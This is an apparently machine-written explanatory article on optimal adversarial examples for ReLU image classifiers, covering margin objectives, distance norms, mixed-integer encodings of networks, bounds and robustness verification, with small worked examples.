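# Optimal adversarial examples: the worst-case change to an input within a given radius

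## What is an adversarial example, and what makes one optimal?

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning model that has been deliberately and slightly altered so that the model gives a wrong answer. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the usual illustration of a network that labels a picture of a panda correctly but gives a different label to a copy that a person can't tell from the original. An optimal adversarial example is the input, among all those within a fixed distance of the original, for which the model most favours a chosen wrong answer over the right one. Calling an example optimal is therefore a claim about every input within that distance, and there are far too many to try one by one.

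### Classifiers and their scores

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. Much of the work on this subject uses MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each image is a list of 784 grey levels between 0 and 1, and the classes are the ten digits. For each image, the network computes ten raw scores called logits, one per digit, and predicts the digit with the largest logit.

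Most classifiers then turn the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess, 2017) gives a three-class example in which logits of −1, 2 and 3 become probabilities of about 0.01, 0.27 and 0.72. Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so it isn't needed to find which class has the highest score. Cheng and colleagues leave it out because an exponential does not fit into the linear constraints their method needs.

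The networks here are feed-forward ReLU networks, which compute their logits layer by layer with no loops. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its weights, adds the results together and adds a constant, the bias. This sum z is the neuron's pre-activation. The neuron then applies the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs max(0, z), so a positive sum passes through unchanged and a negative one becomes zero. *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (Plate, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) defines the last layer without the ReLU, so logits can be negative. Each logit is a piecewise linear function of the input, and its slope changes only where some neuron switches between zero and positive output.

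Training adjusts a network's weights and biases to fit a set of examples. The search for an adversarial example keeps the trained weights and biases fixed and varies the input. *Partition-based formulations for mixed-integer optimization of trained ReLU neural networks* (Tsay, Kronqvist and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a search for the extreme cases of a trained model. *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs* (Fischetti and Jo, 2017) points out that fixing the weights makes the problem simpler. During training, the weights and the outputs of the inner layers are both unknown, so the weighted sums contain products of unknowns, which disappear once the weights are fixed. Fischetti and Jo add that a provably best solution is a doubtful goal in training because it can lead to overfitting, whereas an adversarial example is supposed to overfit the network it targets.

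### How far an input may move

The radius, written ε, is the largest distance allowed between the changed input and the original. A norm is the rule for measuring that distance, and three are common. The l∞ norm (l-infinity) takes the largest change to any single pixel, the l1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, and the l2 norm is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

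An image of two pixels is enough to see the difference. Let both pixels have grey level 0.5, and let the radius be 0.1.

| Changed image | l∞ distance | l2 distance | l1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.60, 0.50) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| (0.55, 0.55) | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| (0.57, 0.57) | 0.07 | 0.099 | 0.14 |
| (0.60, 0.60) | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

All three norms allow the first two images. The l1 norm rules out (0.57, 0.57), and only the l∞ norm allows (0.60, 0.60). On a graph with one pixel on each axis, the allowed images fill a square under l∞, a disc inside that square under l2, and a diamond inside that disc under l1.

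The three distances differ more as the number of pixels grows. On an MNIST image, an l∞ radius of 0.1 lets all 784 pixels change by 0.1 at once, which gives an l1 distance of 78.4 and an l2 distance of 2.8, so a radius is hard to interpret without knowing the norm. *Optimization Over Trained Neural Networks* (2024) sets an l1 radius of 5 on MNIST, which is roughly enough to turn five pixels from black to white or to change many pixels by smaller amounts. Biggio and Roli (2017) observe in *Wild Patterns* that l1 limits tend to produce a few heavily altered pixels, like salt-and-pepper noise, while l2 and l∞ limits produce a faint blur over the whole image.

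A changed image must also be valid, with every grey level between 0 and 1. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) defines an adversarial example as any valid input within the allowed region for which some other class outscores the correct one. If j is the correct class and k a chosen wrong class, with logits f_j(x) and f_k(x), the margin f_k(x) − f_j(x) is positive exactly when k outscores j. An optimal adversarial example has the largest margin in the region.

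### Local and global maxima

Finding the largest margin is awkward because the margin can have several peaks. Take an image of a single pixel x, with original value 0.5 and radius 0.3, so that x may lie anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. Suppose that a small network with three ReLU neurons produces the margin

1 − 20·max(0, x − 0.2) + 30·max(0, x − 0.4) − 15·max(0, x − 0.6).

The margin is 1 at x = 0.2. It falls in a straight line to −3 at 0.4, rises to −1 at 0.6 and falls again to −2 at 0.8. A search that starts at the original input, where the margin is −2, and always moves toward a higher margin will go right and stop at 0.6. This is a local maximum, meaning that no nearby input has a higher margin. The margin there is still negative, so the input is still classified correctly and the search fails to find an adversarial example. The input x = 0.2 is adversarial because its margin is positive, and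 it is the global maximum because no allowed input has a higher margin.

Gradient-based attacks, which improve an input by following the slope of a loss, face this difficulty on a much larger scale. In *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017, first published in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues defined the attacker's problem as finding the best score within a maximum distance, and warned that descent may settle in a local optimum where the attack fails. Fischetti and Jo had a similar problem when they searched for inputs that maximise the output of a single neuron. Their preliminary gradient method often failed to find any input that activated the neuron.

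### Lower and upper bounds

Every allowed input gives a lower bound on the true maximum margin, because the maximum is at least as large as any margin already found. In the example, the original input gives a lower bound of −2, the uphill search raises it to −1, and a lucky guess of 0.2 raises it to 1. More guesses might raise the bound further, but without a picture of the whole curve, they can't show that 0.2 is the best choice.

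That requires an upper bound, a value that provably no allowed input exceeds, and proving one takes an argument that covers all allowed inputs at once. A crude bound treats the three neurons independently. The two negative terms are at most 0 and the positive term is at most 30 × 0.4 = 12, so the margin cannot exceed 13. This bound is correct but nearly useless, because it assumes x is 0.2 for one neuron and 0.8 for another.

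Splitting the range at 0.4 works better. To the left of 0.4, the second and third neurons are off, and the margin is 1 − 20(x − 0.2), which is never more than 1. To the right, the first two neurons are on and the third can only lower the margin, so the margin is at most 10x − 7. This is also never more than 1, because x stops at 0.8. So 1 is an upper bound for the whole region, and it equals the margin already found at 0.2. That makes the input 0.2 optimal, meaning that it attains this margin and a proof rules out anything higher.

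A solver stops when the gap between the bounds falls below a small tolerance, or when its time runs out. If time runs out, the input it has found may be an adversarial example, but it has not been proven to be the worst one. The upper bound can still be useful. If it is negative, class k cannot outscore class j anywhere within the radius, so the network is safe around this input for that pair of classes. A bound is more useful the tighter it is. Strong, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks*, give the example of a self-driving car whose most extreme steering angle is bounded between −40 and 80 degrees. That range may be correct, but it is too wide to be much help in predicting how the car will behave.

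### What "optimal" leaves open

An adversarial example is optimal only for a particular network, original input, wrong class, norm and radius. It need not look natural, because the objective does not measure resemblance to real data. Biggio and colleagues had to add a separate term to their objective to steer attacks towards inputs resembling legitimate ones. The inputs that Fischetti and Jo proved optimal for activating single neurons showed no recognisable pattern.

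An optimal adversarial example need not be the least visible one, because the radius only caps the size of the change, and a smaller change within it does not count as better. The norm is also only a rough measure of what people see, as Carlini and Wagner (2016) concede of all the norms they use in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. A slight rotation of a picture is almost invisible but can be a large change in any of these norms, as *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out. A small change in the norm can also erase an edge that matters to a viewer. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) makes the stronger claim that closeness in a norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike.

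The same caution applies to transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example built against one network to fool another. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, built examples against a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. That network misclassified all of them, while a similar network with layers of 200 neurons misclassified 6.6%. Those examples were the smallest changes the search could find, so larger ones might well transfer better. But an optimal example fits one network as closely as possible, and *An Evolutionary, Gradient-Free, Query-Efficient, Black-Box Algorithm for Generating Adversarial Instances* (2022) suggests that attacks made with full access to a network may overfit to it. Transfer also depends heavily on the choice of source network. According to *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*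 (2023), an attacker who picks it at random has almost an even chance of doing worse than one who attacks the target directly without seeing inside it.

*A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* (Croce and Hein, 2018) uses "optimal" in a different sense, to mean the adversarial input with the smallest change that alters the decision. This is the minimum-distortion problem, which solves for the radius instead of fixing it in advance.

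### Linear and mixed-integer programs

The proofs in this field mostly come from two kinds of optimisation problem. One is the linear program, which means finding the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum of unknowns that must satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities. Efficient methods for solving linear programs have existed for decades, and every local maximum is also a global one.

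A mixed-integer linear program, or MILP, is a linear program in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. For a ReLU network, these unknowns are each 0 or 1 and record whether a particular neuron is on or off. This requirement generally makes the problem much harder, but it lets linear constraints describe a function with bends. Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2023), in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, trace this line of work to the fact that ReLU networks are made of straight pieces, which suit the tools of linear optimisation.

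### From discovery to exact methods

As early as 2004, researchers showed that a few well-chosen words could get a message past a linear spam filter, but the term "adversarial example" dates from December 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues found that barely perceptible changes could make image networks err. They wanted the smallest such change but settled for an approximation, calling the exact computation a hard problem. A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, defined the phenomenon by "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations", though their fast method for producing them did not prove that any perturbation was the worst case. Several exact methods for networks of appreciable size appeared in 2017. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, extended a standard algorithm for linear programs to handle ReLUs directly.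 They proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU neurons each, when dedicated tools could handle only 10 to 20 hidden neurons. Cheng and colleagues used mixed-integer programming to compute the largest disturbance a classifier tolerates. Lomuscio and Maganti (2017), in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, wrote a network as linear constraints with one on/off variable per neuron to decide whether it could ever produce a given output. Tjeng and colleagues tightened this kind of encoding until it could handle networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs. Fischetti and Jo used it on networks with at most 70 hidden neurons to build adversarial examples, with a proof that no smaller total change would meet their conditions. By 2021 Tsay and colleagues were using "optimal adversarial examples", meaning those with the largest margin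 within a radius, as a standard test for new encodings.

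## Why maximise the difference between two logits, and how is the problem written?

The optimal adversary problem starts from a trained network, an original input x̄ of correct class j, a chosen wrong class k and a radius ε. Like any optimisation problem, it has an objective, which is the quantity to maximise, and constraints, which are the conditions that a solution must satisfy:

maximise f_k(x) − f_j(x)

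subject to

- ‖x − x̄‖ ≤ ε, so that the input stays within the radius
- 0 ≤ x_i ≤ 1 for every pixel i, so that the image is valid
- z¹ = W¹x + b¹ and h¹ = max(0, z¹) for the first hidden layer, and the same pair of equations for each later hidden layer, with the previous layer's outputs in place of x
- f = Wᴸhᴸ⁻¹ + bᴸ for the logits

The weights W and biases b are constants. The unknowns are the input x, the pre-activations z, the neuron outputs h and the logits f, but x determines all the others. Fischetti and Jo note that running the network on any allowed input therefore gives a complete solution that satisfies every constraint, so a solver always has a starting point. In many other problems with on/off variables, finding even one valid solution is hard.

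Under the l∞ norm, the first two constraints restrict each pixel to the interval from the larger of 0 and x̄_i − ε to the smaller of 1 and x̄_i + ε. With a radius of 0.1, a grey pixel of 0.5 can range from 0.4 to 0.6, but a black pixel of 0 can only range from 0 to 0.1.

The l1 norm takes slightly more work because it contains absolute values, which aren't linear. Gurobi's *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a worked example in the documentation of a commercial solver, adds an unknown d_i for each pixel. It requires d_i ≥ x_i − x̄_i and d_i ≥ x̄_i − x_i, and it limits the sum of the d_i to ε. Each d_i must be at least as large as the change to its pixel and can equal it, so the constraints allow exactly the images within l1 distance ε of the original. The l2 norm leads to a quadratic expression. Tjeng and colleagues note that none of the three norms adds whole-number unknowns.

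Some papers write the problem with the signs reversed. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) defines the margin as the correct logit minus the wrong one and minimises it, so in its notation a positive value is safe.

### A network small enough to solve by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, three hidden neurons and two classes:

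- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 1)
- h₃ = ReLU(1 − x₁)
- f_j = 2 − 0.5h₃
- f_k = 3h₁ + 3h₂

The original input is (0, 0), the norm is l∞ and the radius is 1. There is no separate valid range, so the allowed inputs fill the square in which both coordinates lie between −1 and 1. The margin is −2 + 3h₁ + 3h₂ + 0.5h₃.

| Input | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | f_j | f_k | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
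| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| (−1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) are both optimal adversarial examples. The margin is convex because it is a constant plus ReLUs with positive coefficients. This means that along the straight line between any two inputs, the margin never rises above the line joining its values at the two ends. A convex function on a square reaches its maximum at a corner. The margin is 1 at the two right-hand corners and −1 at the two left-hand corners, so no allowed input has a margin above 1.

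Troxell and colleagues use the same fact to build test networks with known answers. It seldom helps with a trained network, where some coefficients are negative, so the margin can peak away from the corners. Even if the margin were convex, checking every corner would be hard for an MNIST image, because a box in 784 dimensions has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners.

### Why the objective is a difference

Maximising the difference takes both logits into account, whereas optimising either one alone can leave the input correctly classified. In the example network, the correct logit f_j is lowest along the left edge of the square, where it is 1, but f_k is 0 there, so the network still classifies those inputs correctly. At both optimal adversarial examples, f_j is 2, its highest value in the square, but f_k is 3, so the network classifies them as k. Maximising f_k alone can fail in other networks, because a change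 that raises the wrong logit may raise the correct one even more.

The difference is also linear in the logits, so the only nonlinearities in the problem come from the ReLUs, which a MILP can represent. Strong and colleagues pose the general problem of maximising any weighted sum of a network's outputs, and the margin is the case with weight 1 on f_k, −1 on f_j and 0 on everything else. The problem can leave out softmax when comparing two classes, because the ratio of their probabilities, p_k/p_j, equals e^(f_k − f_j) and is therefore largest at the input with the largest margin.

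Cross-entropy is the more familiar alternative, because training usually minimises it and many attacks maximise it. For a single input it is −log p_j, where p_j is the probability of the correct class and the logarithm is natural. In terms of the logits, it equals

log(1 + the sum of e^(f_i − f_j) over all wrong classes i).

This sum runs over every wrong class, so a large number of wrong classes with moderate logits can raise the loss more than one wrong class with a high logit. For example, a ten-class classifier might give the correct class a logit of 0 on two different inputs. If the nine wrong logits are all −0.1 on the first input, the loss is 2.21 and the classifier is right. If one wrong logit is 1 and the other eight are −5 on the second input, the loss is 1.33 and the classifier is wrong. An attack that chose between these inputs by maximising cross-entropy would take the first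 and miss the adversarial example. An attack that maximised the largest margin would take the second, because its largest margin is 1, compared with −0.1 for the first.

This problem grows with the number of classes, K. If no wrong class outscores the correct one, p_j is at least 1/K, so the loss is at most log K. If some wrong class does outscore it, p_j is below one half, so the loss is above log 2, or 0.69. With ten classes, a loss between 0.69 and 2.30 can therefore occur whether or not a wrong class outscores the correct one, and with 1,000 classes the upper limit rises to 6.91. With two classes, as in the example network, the limits coincide and the loss is log(1 + e^margin). This increases with the margin, so the same inputs maximise both.

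*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) makes this argument with a limiting case. It compares two classifiers. The first gives almost equal probability to all K classes, with the correct class slightly ahead. The second splits almost all the probability between the correct class and a wrong one, with the wrong one slightly ahead. As K grows, the first classifier's loss grows without limit, while the second's stays near log 2. Even a perfect search for the highest cross-entropy can therefore miss an existing adversarial example.

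Robey and colleagues also prove that the margin does not have this defect. If the largest margin over all allowed inputs and all wrong classes is positive, the input that attains it is adversarial, and if it is zero or negative, there is no adversarial example within the radius. The proof uses only the definition of a misclassification, so it holds for any classifier that predicts the highest-scoring class, whether or not it uses ReLUs.

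### One wrong class or all of them

The problem as written is targeted, meaning that it fixes the wrong class k in advance. The untargeted version allows any wrong class, so its solution is the largest margin over all of them. The simplest way to find it is to solve the targeted problem once for each wrong class (nine times for MNIST) and take the largest result.

Solving only one of the nine problems gives a lower bound on the untargeted maximum. Tsay and colleagues picked the wrong class at random for their optimal adversary tests, and Gurobi uses the class with the second-highest score on the original image. Gurobi's choice is sensible, but that class may not be the worst one, because a logit that starts lower may rise further within the radius.

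The network is vulnerable if the maximum for any wrong class is positive, so a proof of safety has to cover every wrong class. Troxell and colleagues found an open-source verification program whose preliminary MILP stage appeared to return only the answer for the last class it checked. If an adversarial example existed for an earlier class but not for the last one, the program could report that none existed. The developers have since corrected the error.

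The alternative is to solve a single problem that maximises the largest wrong logit minus the correct one. The largest wrong logit, t, is difficult to express with linear constraints. If t only has to be at least as large as every wrong logit, a solver that maximises t can raise it without limit. Requiring t to be no larger than any of them makes it the smallest wrong logit instead.

Tjeng and colleagues get around this by adding an unknown a_i for each class, which is 0 or 1, and requiring exactly one of them to be 1. When a_i = 1, the constraint t ≤ f_i applies. When a_i = 0, a constant loosens that constraint so far that it has no effect. The solver therefore chooses which wrong class to use as well as the input. Some classes can be left out before the search begins. For example, if one wrong logit can never fall below −2 within the radius, another that can never rise above −3 cannot be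 the largest.

Solving a separate problem for each class gives the same overall maximum as solving a single problem over all classes, because the order of maximising over inputs and classes does not matter. Separate problems are simpler, can be solved in parallel and give a result for each class. In a single problem, a good adversarial example for one class can help rule out the others.

In the targeted version, a positive margin means that k outscores j, but a third class may outscore both, in which case the network makes a mistake without predicting k. An attacker who needs the network to predict k can add the constraint f_k ≥ f_i for every other class i, and these constraints are also linear. Tjeng and colleagues describe a looser variant in which the prediction may be any member of a chosen set of classes.

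Fischetti and Jo required the wrong digit's output to be at least 20% larger than every other output. This works in their networks because the last layer also has ReLUs, so no output is negative. With ordinary logits, which can be negative, the condition can hold even when two logits are tied. If both are −1, for example, it holds because −1 is larger than 1.2 × (−1) = −1.2. Requiring a fixed difference, such as f_k ≥ f_i + 1, avoids this problem.

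### Verification and minimum distortion

Verification means deciding whether a network misclassifies any input within the radius. For a given pair of classes, only the sign of the largest margin matters, so a solver can stop as soon as it finds an input with a positive margin or its upper bound on the margin falls to zero or below.

The Gurobi example stops in this way. Its network has two hidden layers of 50 neurons, the original image is a 4 and the l1 radius is 5. The solver first finds an image with a margin of −8.98, then one with a margin of 9.40, which the network classifies as a 9. It stops there, after about two seconds, with an upper bound of 488.3. This completely answers the verification problem, but it is a very loose answer to the optimal adversary problem because the largest margin could lie anywhere between 9.40 and 488.3.

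The minimum-distortion problem exchanges the roles of the margin and the distance:

minimise ‖x − x̄‖ subject to f_k(x) ≥ f_j(x), the valid range and the network's equations.

Papers use different names for this problem. *FormuEvo* (2026), which uses a language model to search for faster formulations of optimisation problems, calls the l1 version "neural network verification".

This formulation counts a tie between the two classes as a success, whereas Tjeng and colleagues count an input as adversarial only if a wrong class is strictly ahead. Allowing ties ensures that a smallest distance exists. With a strict inequality, there could be adversarial examples at every distance above some limit but none at the limit itself.

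The optimal adversary problem is also easier for a solver to start, because any image within the radius satisfies its constraints. In the minimum-distortion problem, even the first solution has to be an adversarial example or a tie. Tsay and colleagues found minimum-distortion problems considerably harder, which they attribute to the lack of a fixed radius to narrow the range of each neuron. With the standard encoding and a one-hour limit per problem, they solved all 100 optimal adversary problems at an l1 radius of 5 on a network with two layers of 50 neurons, and 52 minimum-distortion problems on the same network.

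### How the largest margin grows with the radius

Let v(ε) be the largest margin within radius ε. It never falls as ε grows, because every input allowed at a smaller radius is still allowed at a larger one. It is also continuous, because the network's output is continuous. So if v is negative at a small radius and positive at a larger one, it must reach zero in between, and the smallest radius at which it does is the minimum distortion for class k. The smallest of these radii over all the wrong classes is the untargeted minimum distortion. For images, v stops rising once the radius covers every valid image. If v is still negative then, no valid image makes k outscore j.

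In the example network, the candidates for the maximum are the inputs on the left edge of the allowed square, such as (−ε, 0), and the two right-hand corners, (ε, ε) and (ε, −ε).

| Radius ε | Margin at (−ε, 0) | Margin at (ε, ε) | v(ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| 0.5 | −1.25 | −1.75 | −1.25 |
| 0.6 | −1.2 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| 0.7 | −1.15 | −0.65 | −0.65 |
| 9/11 (about 0.818) | −1.09 | 0 | 0 |
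| 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

On the left edge, h₁ and h₂ are off and h₃ = 1 + ε, so the margin is −1.5 + 0.5ε. At the corner (ε, ε), h₁ switches on once ε passes 0.5, and the margin is then 3(2ε − 1) − 2 + 0.5(1 − ε) = −4.5 + 5.5ε. For radii up to 1, v(ε) is the larger of −1.5 + 0.5ε and −4.5 + 5.5ε. The two are equal at ε = 0.6, where the best direction switches from left to right. The second expression reaches zero at ε = 4.5/5.5 = 9/11, which is the minimum distortion.

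The switch shows how misleading the behaviour near the original input can be. Close to (0, 0), the margin rises only towards the left, by 0.5 per unit of distance. At that rate, a tie would require a radius of 3, more than three times the true minimum distortion. The corner (ε, ε) has a lower margin than the original input until the radius is well past 0.5, and then it becomes the point with the highest margin within the radius.

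Because v never falls as the radius grows, a program that only checks whether a fixed radius is safe can still find the minimum distortion by repeated halving, as Tjeng and colleagues point out. In the example network, the checks give "safe" at 0.5 and 0.75, "unsafe" at 0.875 and "safe" at 0.8125. These four runs place the minimum distortion between 0.8125 and 0.875, and each further run halves the interval.

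The same method works for the largest margin at a fixed radius, where each step checks whether the margin can exceed a given value. Strong and colleagues call this the naive approach because each run takes a lot of computation and repeats much of the earlier runs' work. They proposed building the optimisation into the verification program instead.

The curve helps explain which problems are hard. Tsay and colleagues found verification difficult at moderate radii. At large radii, where v is well above zero, a misclassified input is easy to find and the run can stop early. The optimal adversary problem can't stop early in this way, and it became harder as they increased the radius. Troxell and colleagues create difficult tests by computing a network's exact minimum distortion, where v reaches zero, and setting the radius just below it, so that the network is only just safe.

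### What the size of the margin adds

Class k can outscore class j within the radius if and only if the largest margin is positive, and the size of that margin is the difference in their scores. At (1, 1) in the example network the margin is 1, so class k has e¹, or about 2.7, times the probability of class j (73% against 27%). In the Gurobi example the margin is 9.40, so the ratio is about 12,000. Both inputs are adversarial, but the second network is far more confident in its wrong answer.

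The size of a negative maximum is also useful, because it determines how much the logits can change without invalidating the proof of safety. Suppose rounding, or a small update to the network, changes each logit by at most δ. The margin then changes by at most 2δ. If the largest margin was −0.5, the network remains safe as long as δ is below 0.25, whereas a largest margin of −0.001 requires δ to be below 0.0005.

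The size of the change in output matters most when the output is a physical quantity, such as a self-driving car's steering angle. Strong and colleagues ask how far the wheel could mistakenly turn if every pixel of the camera image had an error of up to 5%, and a yes-or-no result would not give that angle.

The size of the largest margin is not a reliable way to compare the vulnerability of classifiers, because logits have no fixed unit. Multiplying all the weights and biases in the last layer of the example network by 10 changes the logits to f_j = 20 − 5h₃ and f_k = 30h₁ + 30h₂, and raises the largest margin from 1 to 10. The softmax probabilities also change, with class k going from 73% to more than 99.99% at (1, 1), but every prediction stays the same, the same two inputs are optimal and the minimum distortion is still 9/11. Judged by its largest margin, the second network would seem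 ten times as vulnerable as the first, although the same attacks succeed against both.

Margins can therefore be compared across images, wrong classes or radii for one network, but not directly across networks. The minimum distortion avoids this problem because it is a distance between inputs. Another solution is to divide the largest margin by a quantity on the same scale, such as the size of the margin at the original input. The two versions of the example network then give 1/1.5 and 10/15, which are equal. Troxell and colleagues made a similar correction when they measured how loose an upper bound was on different test networks. The gap between the bound and the worst margin they had sampled depended strongly on the scale of the logits, so they divided it by the size of that sampled margin.

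## How can a trained network be written as constraints?

Under the l∞ or l1 norm, the ReLUs are the only nonlinear part of the optimal adversary problem. It is therefore enough to express one neuron, h = max(0, z), where z is the pre-activation and h the output, using linear constraints and an unknown that must be 0 or 1. Repeating these constraints for every neuron describes the whole network, because each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs.

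### Four inequalities and an on/off variable

Suppose z lies between a lower limit L < 0 and an upper limit U > 0 for every allowed input. The big-M formulation adds four inequalities and an unknown a, which must be 0 or 1.

| Constraint | With a = 0 (off) | With a = 1 (on) |
|---|---|---|
| h ≥ 0 | h ≥ 0 | h ≥ 0 |
| h ≥ z | h ≥ z | h ≥ z |
| h ≤ U·a | h ≤ 0 | h ≤ U |
| h ≤ z − L·(1 − a) | h ≤ z − L | h ≤ z |

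When a = 0, the first and third constraints force h to be 0. The second then requires z to be 0 or less, and the fourth holds because z is never below L. When a = 1, the second and fourth constraints force h to equal z. The first then requires z to be 0 or more, and the third holds because z is never above U. Either way h = max(0, z), so the solver cannot switch a neuron off while its pre-activation is positive. If z is 0, a can take either value, and h is 0 in both cases.

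The encoding is therefore exact. As long as every a is 0 or 1, the constraints allow only the network's real outputs. The name comes from the constants U and −L, traditionally written M, which must be large enough that a constraint has no effect when the on/off variable a is set to turn it off.

Fischetti and Jo derive the same model differently. They write the pre-activation z as h − s, where h and s are both at least 0, and h is meant to be the positive part of z and s the negative part. This equation alone does not determine h and s, because a pre-activation of 1 could be 1 − 0 or 6 − 5. An on/off variable is needed to force one of the two to zero. Fischetti and Jo state this as a pair of if-then conditions, which modern solvers accept and can convert into big-M inequalities.

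### Inputs, pooling and stable neurons

The l∞ ball needs only two limits for each pixel, but the l1 ball adds many unknowns and constraints. Gurobi's worked example, with 784 pixels and 100 hidden neurons, has 1,679 linear constraints. Of these, 1,569 are for the l1 ball (two per pixel and one for the total) and 110 are for the network's weighted sums.

Many other kinds of layer cost nothing extra. Convolutions, average pooling, the shortcut connections of residual networks and batch normalisation are all linear once training is over, as Tjeng and colleagues note. Max pooling, which passes on the largest of several values, is not. It can use the same encoding as the largest wrong logit in the previous section, with one on/off variable a_i for each value v_i. Here the output y must also be at least as large as every v_i, because a solver may gain by lowering it. The other constraint is

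y ≤ v_i + (1 − a_i)·(u − l_i),

where l_i is the lower limit of v_i and u is the highest upper limit among the other values. The constant u − l_i is just large enough to make the constraint harmless when a_i = 0.

These constants can be far too large when the values depend on the same inputs. For example, suppose the network computes the larger of 10x and 9.9x + 0.05, with x between 0 and 1. Using the two ranges separately gives a constant of 9.95 in the constraint for 10x, but 9.9x + 0.05 never exceeds 10x by more than 0.05. Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018), in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, bound the difference directly, which gives a constant of 0.05.

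A ReLU neuron whose pre-activation never changes sign is called stable and needs no on/off variable. If U is 0 or less, the neuron is always off and h = 0. If L is 0 or more, it is always on and h = z. In the example network from the previous section, the pre-activation of h₃ is 1 − x₁, which lies between 0 and 2 on the allowed square. So h₃ is stable and can be written as the equation h₃ = 1 − x₁. The pre-activations of h₁ and h₂ both range from −3 to 1, so both neurons keep their on/off variables.

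An exact method can handle a network with tens of thousands of ReLUs when most of them are stable. Tjeng and colleagues studied an MNIST network with 48,064 ReLUs, trained to resist changes within an l∞ radius of 0.1. At that radius, an average of 312 neurons per image were unstable, meaning they could be either on or off. The number of unstable neurons depends heavily on the training method. Of two networks with the same design and 4,804 ReLUs each, the one trained to keep a proved upper bound low had 121 unstable neurons, and the one trained on adversarial examples had 546. Anderson and colleagues found that training can also increase stability without targeting robustness. In an ordinary MNIST network, 27.8% of the ReLUs were stable at radius 0.1, and a penalty on large weights during training raised this to 73.1%.

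### What happens when the on/off variables can be fractions

A solver gets its first upper bound by letting every on/off variable take any value from 0 to 1, which turns the MILP into a linear program. This relaxation still allows every real solution, but it also allows false ones. For a single neuron, h can be no larger than U·a, which rises with a, and no larger than z − L·(1 − a), which falls. The highest value of h is where the two limits meet:

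h ≤ U·(z − L)/(U − L).

On a graph of h against z, this line and the constraints h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z enclose a triangle with corners at (L, 0), (0, 0) and (U, U). The ReLU runs along the two lower sides. No smaller convex region contains the ReLU, so the big-M formulation could not be tighter if the range of z were the only information available.

In the example network, the top of the triangle is h₁ ≤ (z₁ + 3)/4 = (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/4 for the first neuron, and h₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/4 for the second. Adding these gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ (x₁ + 2)/2. The margin is −2 + 3h₁ + 3h₂ + 0.5h₃, so it is at most

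−2 + 1.5(x₁ + 2) + 0.5(1 − x₁) = 1.5 + x₁.

This reaches its maximum of 2.5 at every point on the right-hand edge of the square, where x₁ = 1. That maximum is the root bound, meaning the bound before the solver splits the problem into cases. At (1, 0), the relaxation reaches 2.5 with both on/off variables and both neuron outputs at 0.75. In the real network, both neurons output 0 there, and the margin is −2.

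The root bound depends heavily on L and U. Some early encodings used one constant for both sides, the larger of −L and U. For h₁ and h₂, this gives limits of −3 and 3, which are still valid but raise the root bound from 2.5 to 7. Limits of −30 and 10 are also valid but raise it to 43. The exact solution stays the same, since all these encodings agree when the on/off variables are whole numbers, but the solver has more to rule out. When Tjeng and colleagues replaced separate limits with a single constant, their verifier became about a thousand times slower.

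### Where the limits come from

Interval arithmetic bounds each pre-activation with the least computation. It finds the largest possible value by setting every input with a positive weight to its highest value and every input with a negative weight to its lowest, and finds the smallest by doing the reverse. For h₁ this gives a maximum of 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and a minimum of −1 − 1 − 1 = −3. Under the l∞ norm these bounds are exact in the first layer, because each pixel can change independently of the others.

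Under the l1 norm, interval bounds can be very loose even in the first layer. At an l1 radius of 5, any single pixel can take any value from 0 to 1. Interval arithmetic lets all the pixels reach their extremes at once, so a neuron with 784 weights of size 0.05 gets a pre-activation range 39.2 wide. But a total change of 5 can move the pre-activation by at most 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 in either direction. Gurobi's example, which uses this radius, has a root bound of 2,456, while the best margin it finds is 9.40. The solver then adds inequalities that lower the bound to 491 before any case splitting.

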